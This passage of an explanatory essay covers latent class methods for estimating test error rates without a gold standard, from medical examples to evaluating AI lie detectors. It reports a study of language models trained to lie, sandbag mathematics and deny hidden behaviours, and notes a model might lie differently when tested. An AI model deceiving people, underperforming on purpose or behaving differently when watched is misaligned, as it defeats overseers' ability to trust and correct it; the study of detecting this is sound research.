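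Walter and Irwig applied the model to three radiologists who independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. The readers were looking for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. All three found it in 34 men, and none found it in 1,513. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, and the estimates for the readers were:

| | Sensitivity (standard error) | Specificity (standard error) |
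|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0.765 (0.112) | 0.989 (0.004) |
| Reader 2 | 0.644 (0.171) | 0.965 (0.005) |
| Reader 3 | 0.749 (0.119) | 0.990 (0.003) |

The specificities are precise because nearly all the men were healthy. The sensitivities are less precise because they rest on about 90 cases that nobody can identify with certainty. A 95% interval for the second reader's sensitivity would run from about 0.31 to 0.98. Walter and Irwig suggest that this reader may have been less accurate or may have been using different criteria. They add that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3, which would make the second reader look worse than he was.

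The data cannot test the model, because it fits seven estimates to only seven free frequencies. Pepe and Janes illustrate the danger with three hearing tests on 666 people for whom a gold standard was also available. The latent class estimate of prevalence was 54%, but the true figure was 42%. In an earlier version of their paper, they cautioned strongly against using the method with only three tests. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they are less severe, asking investigators to justify their assumptions about dependence from a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

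Low prevalence makes estimation harder still, because every covariance contains the factor π(1 − π). If 1% of the people in the example were diseased instead of 20%, the covariances would be about a sixteenth as large. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, studied tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and found that latent class models fitted poorly when prevalence was low. They concluded that investigators then need gold standard results for at least some people. If lies are rare in ordinary use, evaluators of truth detectors would face the same difficulty.

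### Label switching

The first step of the solution produced two prevalences, 0.20 and 0.80, and the calculation set the second aside by assuming that the tests beat chance. The second is also a complete solution:

| | Prevalence | Se₁, Se₂, Se₃ | Sp₁, Sp₂, Sp₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 |
| Switched | 0.80 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |

The switched solution swaps the labels "diseased" and "healthy". Each test's new sensitivity is one minus its old specificity, and each J changes sign. Each covariance contains the product of two values of J, so it stays the same. T contains the product of three, but its factor 1 − 2π also changes sign, so T stays the same too. Both solutions therefore predict the same eight frequencies, and more data or more tests cannot distinguish them.

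The data show whether each pair of tests is positively or negatively correlated. If test 3 alone were worse than chance, its covariances with tests 1 and 2 would be negative. Investigators therefore need not assume that every test is better than chance. Jaffe and colleagues assume only that more than half are, which is enough to choose a solution.

Investigators can also rule out one of the two labellings with an assumption that looks harmless, such as that one test never gives false positives. Everyone positive on that test must then be diseased.

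### When a unique answer exists

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of free frequencies is a useful first check, but passing it does not guarantee a unique answer. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite a model with three classes and four binary tests. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, but infinitely many sets of values can produce the same data.

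Their own results build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three tests and any number of classes. For each test, every class has a list of probabilities, one for each possible result. By the theorem, if these lists differ enough from class to class, the data determine the size of every class and all the error rates, but not which class is which.

The exact meaning of "enough" depends on each test's Kruskal rank, the largest number k such that any k of its lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For r classes, the three tests' ranks must add up to at least 2r + 2, which is 6 for two classes. A binary test has rank 2 if its J is nonzero and rank 1 if its J is zero. Three binary tests are therefore enough for two classes if both classes contain people and every test has a nonzero J.

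Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to more tests by grouping them into three sets and treating each set as a single test with more possible results. Five binary tests are enough for three or four classes. Exceptions, such as two classes with identical lists, make up a vanishingly small share of the possible parameter values, so the parameters are called "generically" identifiable. The theorem applies only when the number of classes is known, so it can't be used to determine whether a model's beliefs come in two kinds or several.

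In practice, a test that does only slightly better than chance can also make error rates hard to estimate. The follow-up-question classifier did no better than chance on the lies of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, so a study that combined it with a probe and a chain-of-thought judge would in effect have only two tests. Replacing the classifier with the weaker of their two probes would satisfy Kruskal's condition, but the estimates would still be very imprecise. The probes had J values of only about 0.04 and 0.30, so if half the responses were lies, their covariance would be about 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.003. Estimating the judge's J requires dividing by this covariance. In a sample of 1,000 responses, the covariance's standard error would be about 0.008 if each probe flagged around half of them. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the covariance would take roughly 700,000 responses.

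### Adding prior knowledge

Investigators often have only one or two tests, and they traditionally compensated by treating some of the error rates as exactly known. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) replaced those fixed values with ranges. Before seeing the data in a Bayesian analysis, investigators express what they believe about each unknown as a probability distribution, called a prior. They then combine the priors with the data to obtain an updated distribution, called a posterior. Fixing an error rate is the extreme case, in which the prior puts all its probability on one value.

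Joseph and colleagues used data on 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Doctors had tested them for *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm, by examining stool samples and looking for antibodies in blood. The stool test was positive for 25% and the blood test for 77%. Neither figure was a credible estimate of prevalence, because stool examinations miss many infections and antibodies can persist after a cure or react to other parasites.

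A panel of experts used the literature and clinical opinion to give a 95% range for each error rate, such as 5% to 45% for the sensitivity of the stool test. Joseph and colleagues converted each range into a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A beta distribution carries as much information as a sample of a certain size, so one can compare the weight of the experts' opinion with that of the data. For prevalence they used a flat prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

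They calculated the posterior with the Gibbs sampler, which alternates between two steps. It first draws at random how many people with each pattern of results are infected, using provisional values for the prevalence and error rates. It then uses those counts to draw new values for the prevalence and error rates. After many rounds, the values drawn in the second step approximate the posterior.

| | Prior median (95% interval) | Posterior median (95% interval) |
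|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 (0.03–0.98) | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) |
| Stool test: sensitivity | 0.24 (0.07–0.47) | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
| Stool test: specificity | 0.95 (0.89–0.99) | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Blood test: sensitivity | 0.81 (0.63–0.92) | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
| Blood test: specificity | 0.72 (0.31–0.96) | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |

The data narrowed the range for prevalence considerably but added almost no information about specificity. Joseph and colleagues explain that at a prevalence of 76%, only about 39 of the refugees were uninfected. The experts' prior for the stool test's specificity carried as much weight as data from 75 people, so it influenced the estimate more than the refugees' results did.

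A larger sample would not have removed this dependence. Two tests in one population still give only three numbers for five unknowns, so many combinations of values would fit equally well, as in the example of tests 1 and 2. The posterior would concentrate on those combinations, but the priors would determine how plausible each was. A panel with different opinions could therefore estimate a different prevalence from the same data, however many refugees were tested. With three or more good tests, the influence of the priors fades as the sample grows, but only if the model's assumptions hold.

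Priors can also prevent label switching, a particular problem in Bayesian analysis. A sampler that switches between prevalences of 0.20 and 0.80 might give an average of 0.50, which matches neither solution. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, avoided this with priors that made each test more likely to be positive in diseased people than in healthy ones.

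### Melioidosis: revising a gold standard

Melioidosis is an often fatal infection caused by *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a bacterium that lives in the environment in Southeast Asia and northern Australia. Doctors diagnose it by growing the bacterium from blood, urine, pus or other specimens. A positive culture is convincing evidence of melioidosis because healthy people do not normally carry the bacterium. A negative culture is less convincing evidence that a patient doesn't have it, and experienced clinicians often diagnosed melioidosis despite a negative culture. Researchers still used culture as the gold standard for evaluating antibody tests, which performed badly against it.

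Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, reanalysed data on 320 feverish patients with suspected melioidosis at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Each patient had been tested with culture and four antibody tests. Culture was positive for 119 patients (37.2%). The researchers fixed the specificity of culture at 100% and used flat priors for everything else.

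Their first model assumed that all five tests erred independently. It estimated the sensitivity of culture at 60.9%, but it did not fit the data well. It predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five tests, when there were actually 69. Only 298 of 20,000 data sets simulated from the model contained 69 or more such patients. This check was possible because five tests, unlike three, give more independent frequencies than the model has parameters to estimate.

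Their final model allowed the antibody tests to be correlated among infected patients, and it fitted much better. Its estimates differed greatly from those based on culture:

| | Culture as gold standard | Final latent class model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 37.2% | 61.6% (54.4–69.2) |
| Sensitivity of culture | 100% by assumption | 60.2% (51.7–68.5) |
| Specificity of culture | 100% by assumption | 100% by assumption |
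| Specificity of ELISA | 73.1% | 97.9% (92.4–99.9) |
| Positive predictive value of ELISA | 64.5% | 98.3% (93.7–99.9) |

ELISA, one of the antibody tests, was positive for 54 of the 201 patients with a negative culture. With culture as the gold standard, all 54 counted as false positives. According to the latent class model, nearly all of them had melioidosis that culture had missed. ELISA had seemed to have no clinical use, but it now looked like a good way to confirm the disease. A negative culture was correct only 62% of the time, and Limmathurotsakul and colleagues recommended starting treatment in every patient with suspected melioidosis.

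They also compared the estimated prevalence with the patients' hospital records. Besides the 119 patients with a positive culture, they judged that 34 probably had melioidosis, mostly because scans showed characteristic abscesses in the liver or spleen. Another 83 possibly had it, since they had improved on suitable antibiotics or had died before any improvement could appear. The true prevalence could therefore lie between 47.8% and 73.7%, a range that includes the model's estimate. The abscesses are good evidence that culture misses many cases, because they did not depend on the antibody tests. But the records only weakly support the estimate of 60% for culture's sensitivity, since the same range of prevalence is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

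Keddie and colleagues later fitted further models to data from the same patients. They estimated the sensitivity of culture at 60% to 74%, depending on which correlations among the antibody tests they allowed. The best-fitting model allowed these correlations in both infected and uninfected patients and gave a sensitivity of 67% (interval 57% to 79%). Because they too assumed that culture gives no false positives, its sensitivity multiplied by the prevalence must equal the proportion of patients with positive cultures, which was 37.2%. A sensitivity of 67% therefore implies a prevalence of about 56%. None of these models allowed the errors of culture to be correlated with those of the antibody tests.

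Later reviews use the lower figure. *Burden and Risk Factors of Melioidosis in Southeast Asia*, a review of studies from the region, gives the sensitivity of culture as 60% and still describes it as the gold standard. *Current Melioidosis Diagnostic Landscape and Missed Opportunities in Biomarker Development*, a 2026 review, does the same, although it warns that sensitivity varies widely with the type of specimen.

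## Two populations and the assumption of constant accuracy

Two tests in one population give investigators only three free frequencies from which to estimate five unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves this problem without a third test or expert opinion. Investigators give the same two tests to people from two populations, one with a higher rate of disease, and assume that each test is equally accurate in both. That assumption also matters for truth detectors, because evaluators usually measure a detector on one population of lies and hope to use it on another.

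### The Hui–Walter design

Each population supplies three free frequencies, so two populations supply six. If the tests' accuracy is the same in both, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. If accuracy can vary between populations, each new population adds five unknowns but only three frequencies, so the shortfall grows.

| Populations | Free frequencies | Unknowns, constant accuracy | Unknowns, varying accuracy |
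|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |

The covariances used for three tests give the same solution as Hui and Walter's long formulas, but more simply. Population A has the higher prevalence of disease, population B has the lower, and Δ is the difference between the two prevalences.

1. For each test, subtract the share positive in B from the share positive in A. The false-positive rate is the same in both populations and cancels, which leaves J₁ × Δ for test 1 and J₂ × Δ for test 2.
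2. Calculate the covariance of the two tests in each population. As before, it equals π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂.
3. Divide each covariance by the product of the two differences from step 1. The values of J cancel, leaving k = π(1 − π)/Δ² for each population.
4. Solve the two equations for the two prevalences. The solution is Δ = 1/√(1 + 2(k_A + k_B) + (k_A − k_B)²), and the prevalences add up to 1 − Δ(k_A − k_B).

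Step 1 then gives each J, and the sensitivities and specificities follow as they did for three tests. The labels can still switch, so Hui and Walter also assume that the standard test performs better than chance.

The two populations can be subgroups of one population, such as men and women, but their prevalences must differ. If the prevalences are equal, both differences in step 1 are zero and step 3 divides by zero. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard, 2005) used simulations to show how the size of the difference in prevalence affects the precision of the estimates. Suppose two truth detectors each have a J of 0.70, and the lie rates in the two populations are 50% and 45%. The share of responses each detector flags would differ by only 3.5 percentage points between the populations, and with 1,000 responses from each population, the standard error of that difference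 would be about 2.2 points.

### The tuberculosis data

Hui and Walter applied the design to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One set of results came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
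| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

The share of people who test positive is 0.662 higher in the sanatorium than in the school district on the Mantoux test, and 0.657 higher on the Tine test. The covariance between the two tests is 0.186 in the sanatorium and 0.024 in the school district, which gives k values of 0.426 and 0.055 and a Δ of 0.690. The estimated prevalence is 71.7% in the sanatorium and 2.7% in the school district.

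To check the result, Hui and Walter used 362 patients whose pulmonary tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture. The sensitivities in these patients were close to the estimates:

| | Estimated specificity (standard error) | Estimated sensitivity (standard error) | Sensitivity in culture-proven patients (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantoux | 0.993 (0.004) | 0.966 (0.007) | 0.970 (0.009) |
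| Tine | 0.984 (0.006) | 0.969 (0.006) | 0.967 (0.009) |

This is encouraging, but it only checks the sanatorium against itself. The 362 patients come from the same study as the sanatorium data, and those data largely determine the sensitivity figures, because the model estimates that about 948 of the infected people were in the sanatorium and about 15 in the school district. If the tests had missed half the infections in the school district, where people were presumably less ill, the culture results could not have shown it.

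The other assumption, that the tests err independently within each class, is also doubtful in this example. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the Mantoux and Tine tests are both skin tests on the arm, and in both a positive result is a hardened swelling above a certain size after 48 hours. An infected person whose skin reacted weakly could easily test negative on both.

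When the populations differ this much, a simpler method gives similar estimates. In 1969, Greenberg and Jekel suggested treating the standard test as perfect and estimating the new test's false-positive rate where the disease is rare and its false-negative rate where the disease is common. For the Tine test, this gives a false-positive rate of 9/537 = 1.7% and a false-negative rate of 31/918 = 3.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% from the model. Hui and Walter accept that the simpler method is adequate here and recommend theirs for cases where no such extreme populations exist.

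### Why accuracy varies between populations

Many diseases vary in severity, and tests are more likely to miss mild cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease defined by a threshold on a continuous trait, as diabetes is by blood glucose. The test measured the trait with some error, so most of the people it misclassified were near the threshold. When the researchers lowered the average value of the trait, fewer people had the disease, but a larger share of those who did were close to the threshold. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30% across the prevalences they tried.

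A test's accuracy can differ between two populations with the same prevalence. In two simulations, both with a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when values clustered around a single average, but 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups. Usher-Smith and colleagues compare the second case to evaluating a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is. The test would perform worse in the wider community, where some women would be in the first days of pregnancy.

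Rapid tests for COVID-19 show how large the effect can be. *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2025), a systematic review covering people without symptoms, found an average sensitivity of 56.7% at test centres but 41% to 42% in three of the four screening settings. Sensitivity was also lower in samples with less virus. Average specificity across all settings was 99.5%. Earlier editions of the review established that the tests work better in people with symptoms.

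Specificity can also change between populations, when whatever causes false positives is more common among healthy people in one than in the other. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of *Brucella* infection in Tanzanian livestock, points to other bacteria that trigger the same antibody tests and may be more common in some herds than in others. The study assumes constant accuracy but describes this assumption as "difficult to meet".

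The Hui–Walter design is especially vulnerable to this problem because it requires populations with different prevalences, and whatever makes a disease more common may also make it more severe. It is safest to use populations whose prevalences differ for a reason unrelated to how easily the test detects the disease. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of a bacterial infection in New Zealand cattle, divided the animals by island. Farmers mostly move cattle within an island, and the infection spreads mainly through those movements, so prevalence could differ between islands without any difference in the disease itself. The study also paired an antibody test with a test for bacterial DNA. This pairing is closer to Hui and Walter's idea of tests with unrelated bases than a pair of skin tests is.

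### How far the estimates can go wrong

When Toft and colleagues simulated a test whose sensitivity differed between the populations, the estimated sensitivity was biased towards the value in the population with more disease, because most of the information about sensitivity came from that population. This bias seems fairly benign, since investigators would get a kind of average weighted towards the population with more cases.

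Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, showed that this reassuring result depends on one test having perfect specificity. Otherwise, the estimated sensitivity was either higher than both true values or lower than both, and the estimates of prevalence and of the other test's specificity were also wrong. The only remedy they knew of was prior information about at least two of the unknowns.

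An invented example with two truth detectors shows how bad this can be. Both detectors have a specificity of 0.90 everywhere and err independently. In population A, half of the responses are lies, and each detector has a sensitivity of 0.80. In population B, 20% are lies, but they are subtler, and each detector has a sensitivity of only 0.30. For every 1,000 responses, evaluators would see these counts:

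| | Both flag | Only detector 1 flags | Only detector 2 flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 325 | 125 | 125 | 425 |
| Population B | 26 | 114 | 114 | 746 |

The four steps above then give:

| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 in A, 0.30 in B | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Lie rate in A | 50% | 45.4% |
| Lie rate in B | 20% | 1.3% |

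The estimated sensitivity is higher than either true value, as Branscum and colleagues' result allows. The estimated lie rate in B is about 15 times too low. Because the detectors rarely flag the same response in B, the calculation finds almost no lies there and counts most of the flags as false alarms. Every 1,000 responses in B contain 200 lies, of which each detector misses 140, but the estimates imply only 13 lies, of which each detector misses about two.

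The evaluators could not detect the error from the data, because the six estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly and every estimate is plausible. Collecting more responses would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

A third population would help a little, because it would give nine frequencies for seven unknowns. Suppose population C has a lie rate of 30% and the same accuracy as A. Given the share of responses flagged in C, the estimates from A and B would predict that both detectors flag 190 responses in every 1,000, but they actually flag 199. Evaluators would need several thousand responses to distinguish that gap from chance, and they still would not know which population had the different accuracy.

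Assuming constant accuracy can also make a study look more informative than it is. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle. Assuming the test is equally accurate in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals reduces the number of samples needed for the same precision from 80,000 to about 40,000. But if its accuracy differs between the groups, the added precision is spurious, and the shared estimates will be too high for one group and too low for the other.

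*Hui and Walter's latent-class model extended to estimate diagnostic test properties* relaxes the assumption of constant accuracy by giving each group of animals its own sensitivity and specificity, each expressed as a deviation from an overall mean. This makes sense when there are many similar outbreaks, because the typical size of the deviations can be estimated from the data. It would not help much with only two populations, because a single difference gives little information about how much accuracy normally varies.

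### Prompted and trained lies

The best evidence on whether truth detectors have constant accuracy comes from a study Cooney and colleagues published at the UK government's AI Security Institute in June 2026. They tested four detectors on lies they had prompted models to tell and on lies they had trained models to tell.

For the prompted lies, they used 31 openly available models ranging in size from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. The lying prompts used pressure, role-play or direct instructions, and half also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

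For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms from two versions of the language model Qwen, each with one of seven hidden behaviours. These included inventing academic citations, underperforming at mathematics in English, and assuming that the user was a woman. To create each organism, they wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected the base model's answers under those instructions, had GPT-5.5 tidy the answers, and trained the model on them with the instructions removed. The organism then showed the behaviour without being told to and denied it when asked. They excluded the fourteenth combination of model and behaviour because it did not lie consistently enough.

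The detectors were:

- The Apollo probe, the established method described earlier.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, a new method, which asks the model whether it lied and reads its activations as it answers yes or no.
- The follow-up-question classifier, with 50 unrelated questions.
- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro.

The researchers trained the first three separately for every model and organism. They set the threshold of each so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The median results were:

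| | Balanced accuracy: prompted → trained | J: prompted → trained | AUROC: prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.04 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Follow-up questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The medians for prompted lies differ slightly from the study's separate figures for the two base models, which range from 0.84 to 0.95 for the Apollo probe, 0.88 to 0.93 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.76 to 0.80 for the follow-up questions. The fall is large on either set of figures. In the invented example above, a fall in J from 0.70 to 0.20 was enough to ruin the estimates, and the Apollo probe and the follow-up questions did worse than that.

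AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, so part of the problem is the threshold. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. If it continued to flag about 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of lies. A new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing one would require labelled examples of trained lies.

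The share of lies a probe catches can depend heavily on how its threshold was set, even when the lies are prompted. Cooney and colleagues replicated the original work on the Apollo probe and found that its code had set the threshold using scores for individual words, although the probe judges whole responses. Correcting this reduced the share of lies the probe caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73%.

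The fall could be due to training or to a change in what the lies were about. The prompted lies were wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained lies were mostly denials about the model's own behaviour. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the written instructions about the user's gender, without training it on them. The Apollo probe and the follow-up questions still performed at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so changing the subject of the lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its failure on the trained lies. This comparison covers only one base model and one hidden behaviour, so it is unclear how far either result generalises.

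### The judge and the problem of verified beliefs

Of the detectors, the chain-of-thought judge performed best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a J of 0.64. But it scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies by the two base models, so its accuracy was not constant either.

The 0.82 is probably also too high, because of something close to incorporation bias. The judge read the same written reasoning that Cooney and colleagues had used to verify the organisms' beliefs, so the lies that passed their filter were ones the judge was likely to catch.

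It can also be seen as a spectrum effect, with the filter playing the same role as the antenatal clinic. Suppose an organism's reasoning reveals its belief in 60% of its lies, and a judge catches 90% of those lies and 10% of the rest. The judge's sensitivity would be 0.90 on the cases the filter keeps, but 0.58 on all the organism's lies.

Changing the verification method would not remove the difficulty, because any method limits the test cases to lies it can expose. Cooney and colleagues call for research into whether lies that one method can expose are also easier for other methods to detect. If they are, every detector's measured sensitivity will overstate its sensitivity to lies that no available method can verify.

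They did look for evidence of belief beyond the reasoning they had trained. They gave the gender organisms tasks such as translating sentences into languages where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and the organisms used the trained gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles. These results make it less likely that the organisms' behavior is a mere reflex. The evidence is stronger than what Cooney and colleagues found for most earlier organisms in a survey of seven families.

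The researchers distinguish a weak hope, that detectors can contribute to a wider audit, from a strong hope, that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes. The researchers consider the strong hope well out of reach. That seems right, because a confident claim about a new kind of lie would need an error rate that holds for that kind, and these error rates did not carry over even between two kinds of lie that the researchers had made themselves.

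### Which responses could share one accuracy

A detector's accuracy can vary widely between models, so they should not be treated as populations with one accuracy. On prompted lies, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across models, even though Cooney and colleagues had retrained it for each one. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The judge scored 0.98 or 0.99 on several of the strongest models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that does not write out its reasoning before answering.

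Specificity can also differ between populations. Cooney and colleagues asked untrained models about hidden behaviours that the models did not have. Llama falsely confessed in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions, depending on the behaviour, and two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. A detector that relied on such confessions would have a much higher false-alarm rate on Llama than on the Qwen models.

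Different kinds of lie are a doubtful choice for the two populations, even within one model, because a detector's accuracy may differ between them. In the gender experiment, two detectors failed when only the subject and style of the lie changed, and the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained lost much of their accuracy on new lie types. Prompted and trained lies are a worse pair. Tests and ordinary use may be the worst, because a model that recognised a test could lie differently in it.

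The most promising way to create the two populations is to use one model and one kind of question, with lie-inducing prompts for 80% of the responses in the first population and 20% in the second. The lies in both would come from the same prompts, so the detector's sensitivity should be about the same.

Specificity might still differ between the two mixtures, because models sometimes answer honestly when told to lie. Suppose a model lies 90% of the time when told to and never otherwise. Suppose also that a probe correctly labels as honest 95% of the honest answers to ordinary prompts, but only 60% of those the model gives when told to lie. The probe's specificity would be 85% in the first mixture, where the model was told to lie for 29% of the honest answers, and 94% in the second, where that share is 2%. The difference disappears if the model always does as the prompt asks, but then evaluators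 can tell from the prompts which responses are lies and measure accuracy directly.

The design is therefore most useful when a model obeys the prompts often enough to keep specificity nearly constant, but not so reliably that the prompts can serve as labels. Even then, it would estimate accuracy only for lies that those prompts produce. To apply the estimate to lies that a model learned in training, evaluators would have to assume that accuracy stays constant, which Cooney and colleagues' results contradict.

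## The Dawid–Skene method for many raters

Evaluators who doubt that a detector is equally accurate in two populations can stay within one population and add raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates when they choose among any number of categories and nobody knows the right one. They had in mind patient records, in which observers may record the same fact differently. Their method later became popular for combining labels from paid annotators, and AI researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' output.

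### The anaesthetists and their error rates

In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reports that the anaesthetists worked from a standard form for each patient, and that the first rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, while the other four did so once. This makes seven ratings per patient and 315 in all.

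With four categories, sensitivity and specificity do not fully describe a rater. An anaesthetist might recognise the healthiest patients reliably but confuse the two middle categories, or might rate patients as one category healthier than they are. The method therefore gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each possible rating. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives the column's rating to a patient in the row's category. With two categories, the matrix contains only the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements.

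Larger matrices need a lot of data. Each anaesthetist's matrix has 16 cells, of which 12 are free to vary because every row must add up to 1. Five matrices and three free prevalences make 63 unknowns, which had to be estimated from data on only 45 patients.

### The algorithm

If Dawid and Skene had known each patient's true category, they could have filled in the matrices by counting. If they had known the matrices, they could have calculated how probable each category was for each patient. They knew neither, so they used the EM algorithm to alternate between the two calculations:

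1. Start from the votes. If two of three raters put a case in a category, give that category a probability of 2/3 for that case.
2. Estimate the prevalence of each category as its average probability over all cases.
3. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix by counting, with each case weighted by its probability of belonging to the category in question.
4. Recalculate each case's probabilities. For each category, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each rater would have given the rating they did, then divide by the total over all categories.
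5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, classify five responses as lies (+) or honest (−):

| Response | A | B | C | Probability of a lie at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | + | + | − | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | + | − | − | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4 | − | − | + | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | − | − | − | 0.00 | 0.04 |

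The starting probabilities add up to 2.33, so the estimated lie rate is 2.33/5 = 0.467. Rater A flagged responses 1, 2 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 2.00, so A's sensitivity is 2.00/2.33 = 0.857. The probabilities of honesty add up to 2.67, and the two responses that A cleared account for 1.67 of this, so A's specificity is 1.67/2.67 = 0.625. The same counting for all three raters gives:

| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity |
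|---|---|---|
| A | 0.857 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.714 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.571 | 0.750 |

Response 3 has a plus from A and minuses from B and C. If it is a lie, the product in step 4 is 0.467 × 0.857 × 0.286 × 0.429 = 0.049. If it is honest, the product is 0.533 × 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.750 = 0.131. The new probability of a lie is therefore 0.049/(0.049 + 0.131) = 0.27.

Responses 3 and 4 started equal, with one vote each, but response 4 now looks less likely to be a lie. A misses fewer lies than C, so a minus from A is stronger evidence of honesty than a minus from C.

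Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure" way of finding the maximum likelihood estimates. Each round produces estimates that make the observed ratings at least as probable as the previous estimates did. The algorithm can still stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, so several starting points are worth trying. It cannot start from equal probabilities for every case, because every rater would then look useless and the estimates would not change.

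In the example, further rounds lead to probabilities of exactly 1 for the first two responses and exactly 0 for the others. B's estimated error rate is then zero, based on only five responses. Pullin and colleagues note that the original paper also contains estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. Their software avoids such estimates by using a prior equivalent to about eight earlier ratings per true category, 60% of them correct.

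### Comparison with majority vote and latent class models

Majority vote gives every rater the same weight, which wastes information when they differ in ability. Suppose half the cases are lies and one rater is right 95% of the time on both lies and honest responses, while two others are right only 60% of the time. A majority vote would be right 82% of the time. If the Dawid–Skene method estimated the error rates correctly, its answer would match the best rater's even when the other two disagreed, and would be right 95% of the time.

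The gain is often smaller in practice. A tutorial at EACL (2021), a computational linguistics conference, applied the method to judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. The method labelled 743 items correctly (about 93%), three percentage points better than majority vote. When raters are similarly good, the two methods may agree on every case. They do in the earlier example of three tests and 10,000 people, where the class that most tests chose is always the more probable one.

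Even then, majority vote gives misleading error rates. In that example, the third test has a sensitivity of 0.77 when measured against the majority, but its true sensitivity is 0.70. This is incorporation bias, because the reference standard is a majority verdict that includes the test's own vote. With enough cases, and if the tests' errors are independent, the Dawid–Skene method would recover the true value.

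With two categories and one rating from each rater, the Dawid–Skene method is the two-class latent class model described earlier. It also allows more categories, repeated ratings and raters who skip some cases. Pullin and colleagues explain that the method fixes the number of hidden classes at the number of rating categories so that each row of a confusion matrix has a definite meaning. Other latent class models often let the data determine the number of classes.

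### Cases that are hard for everyone

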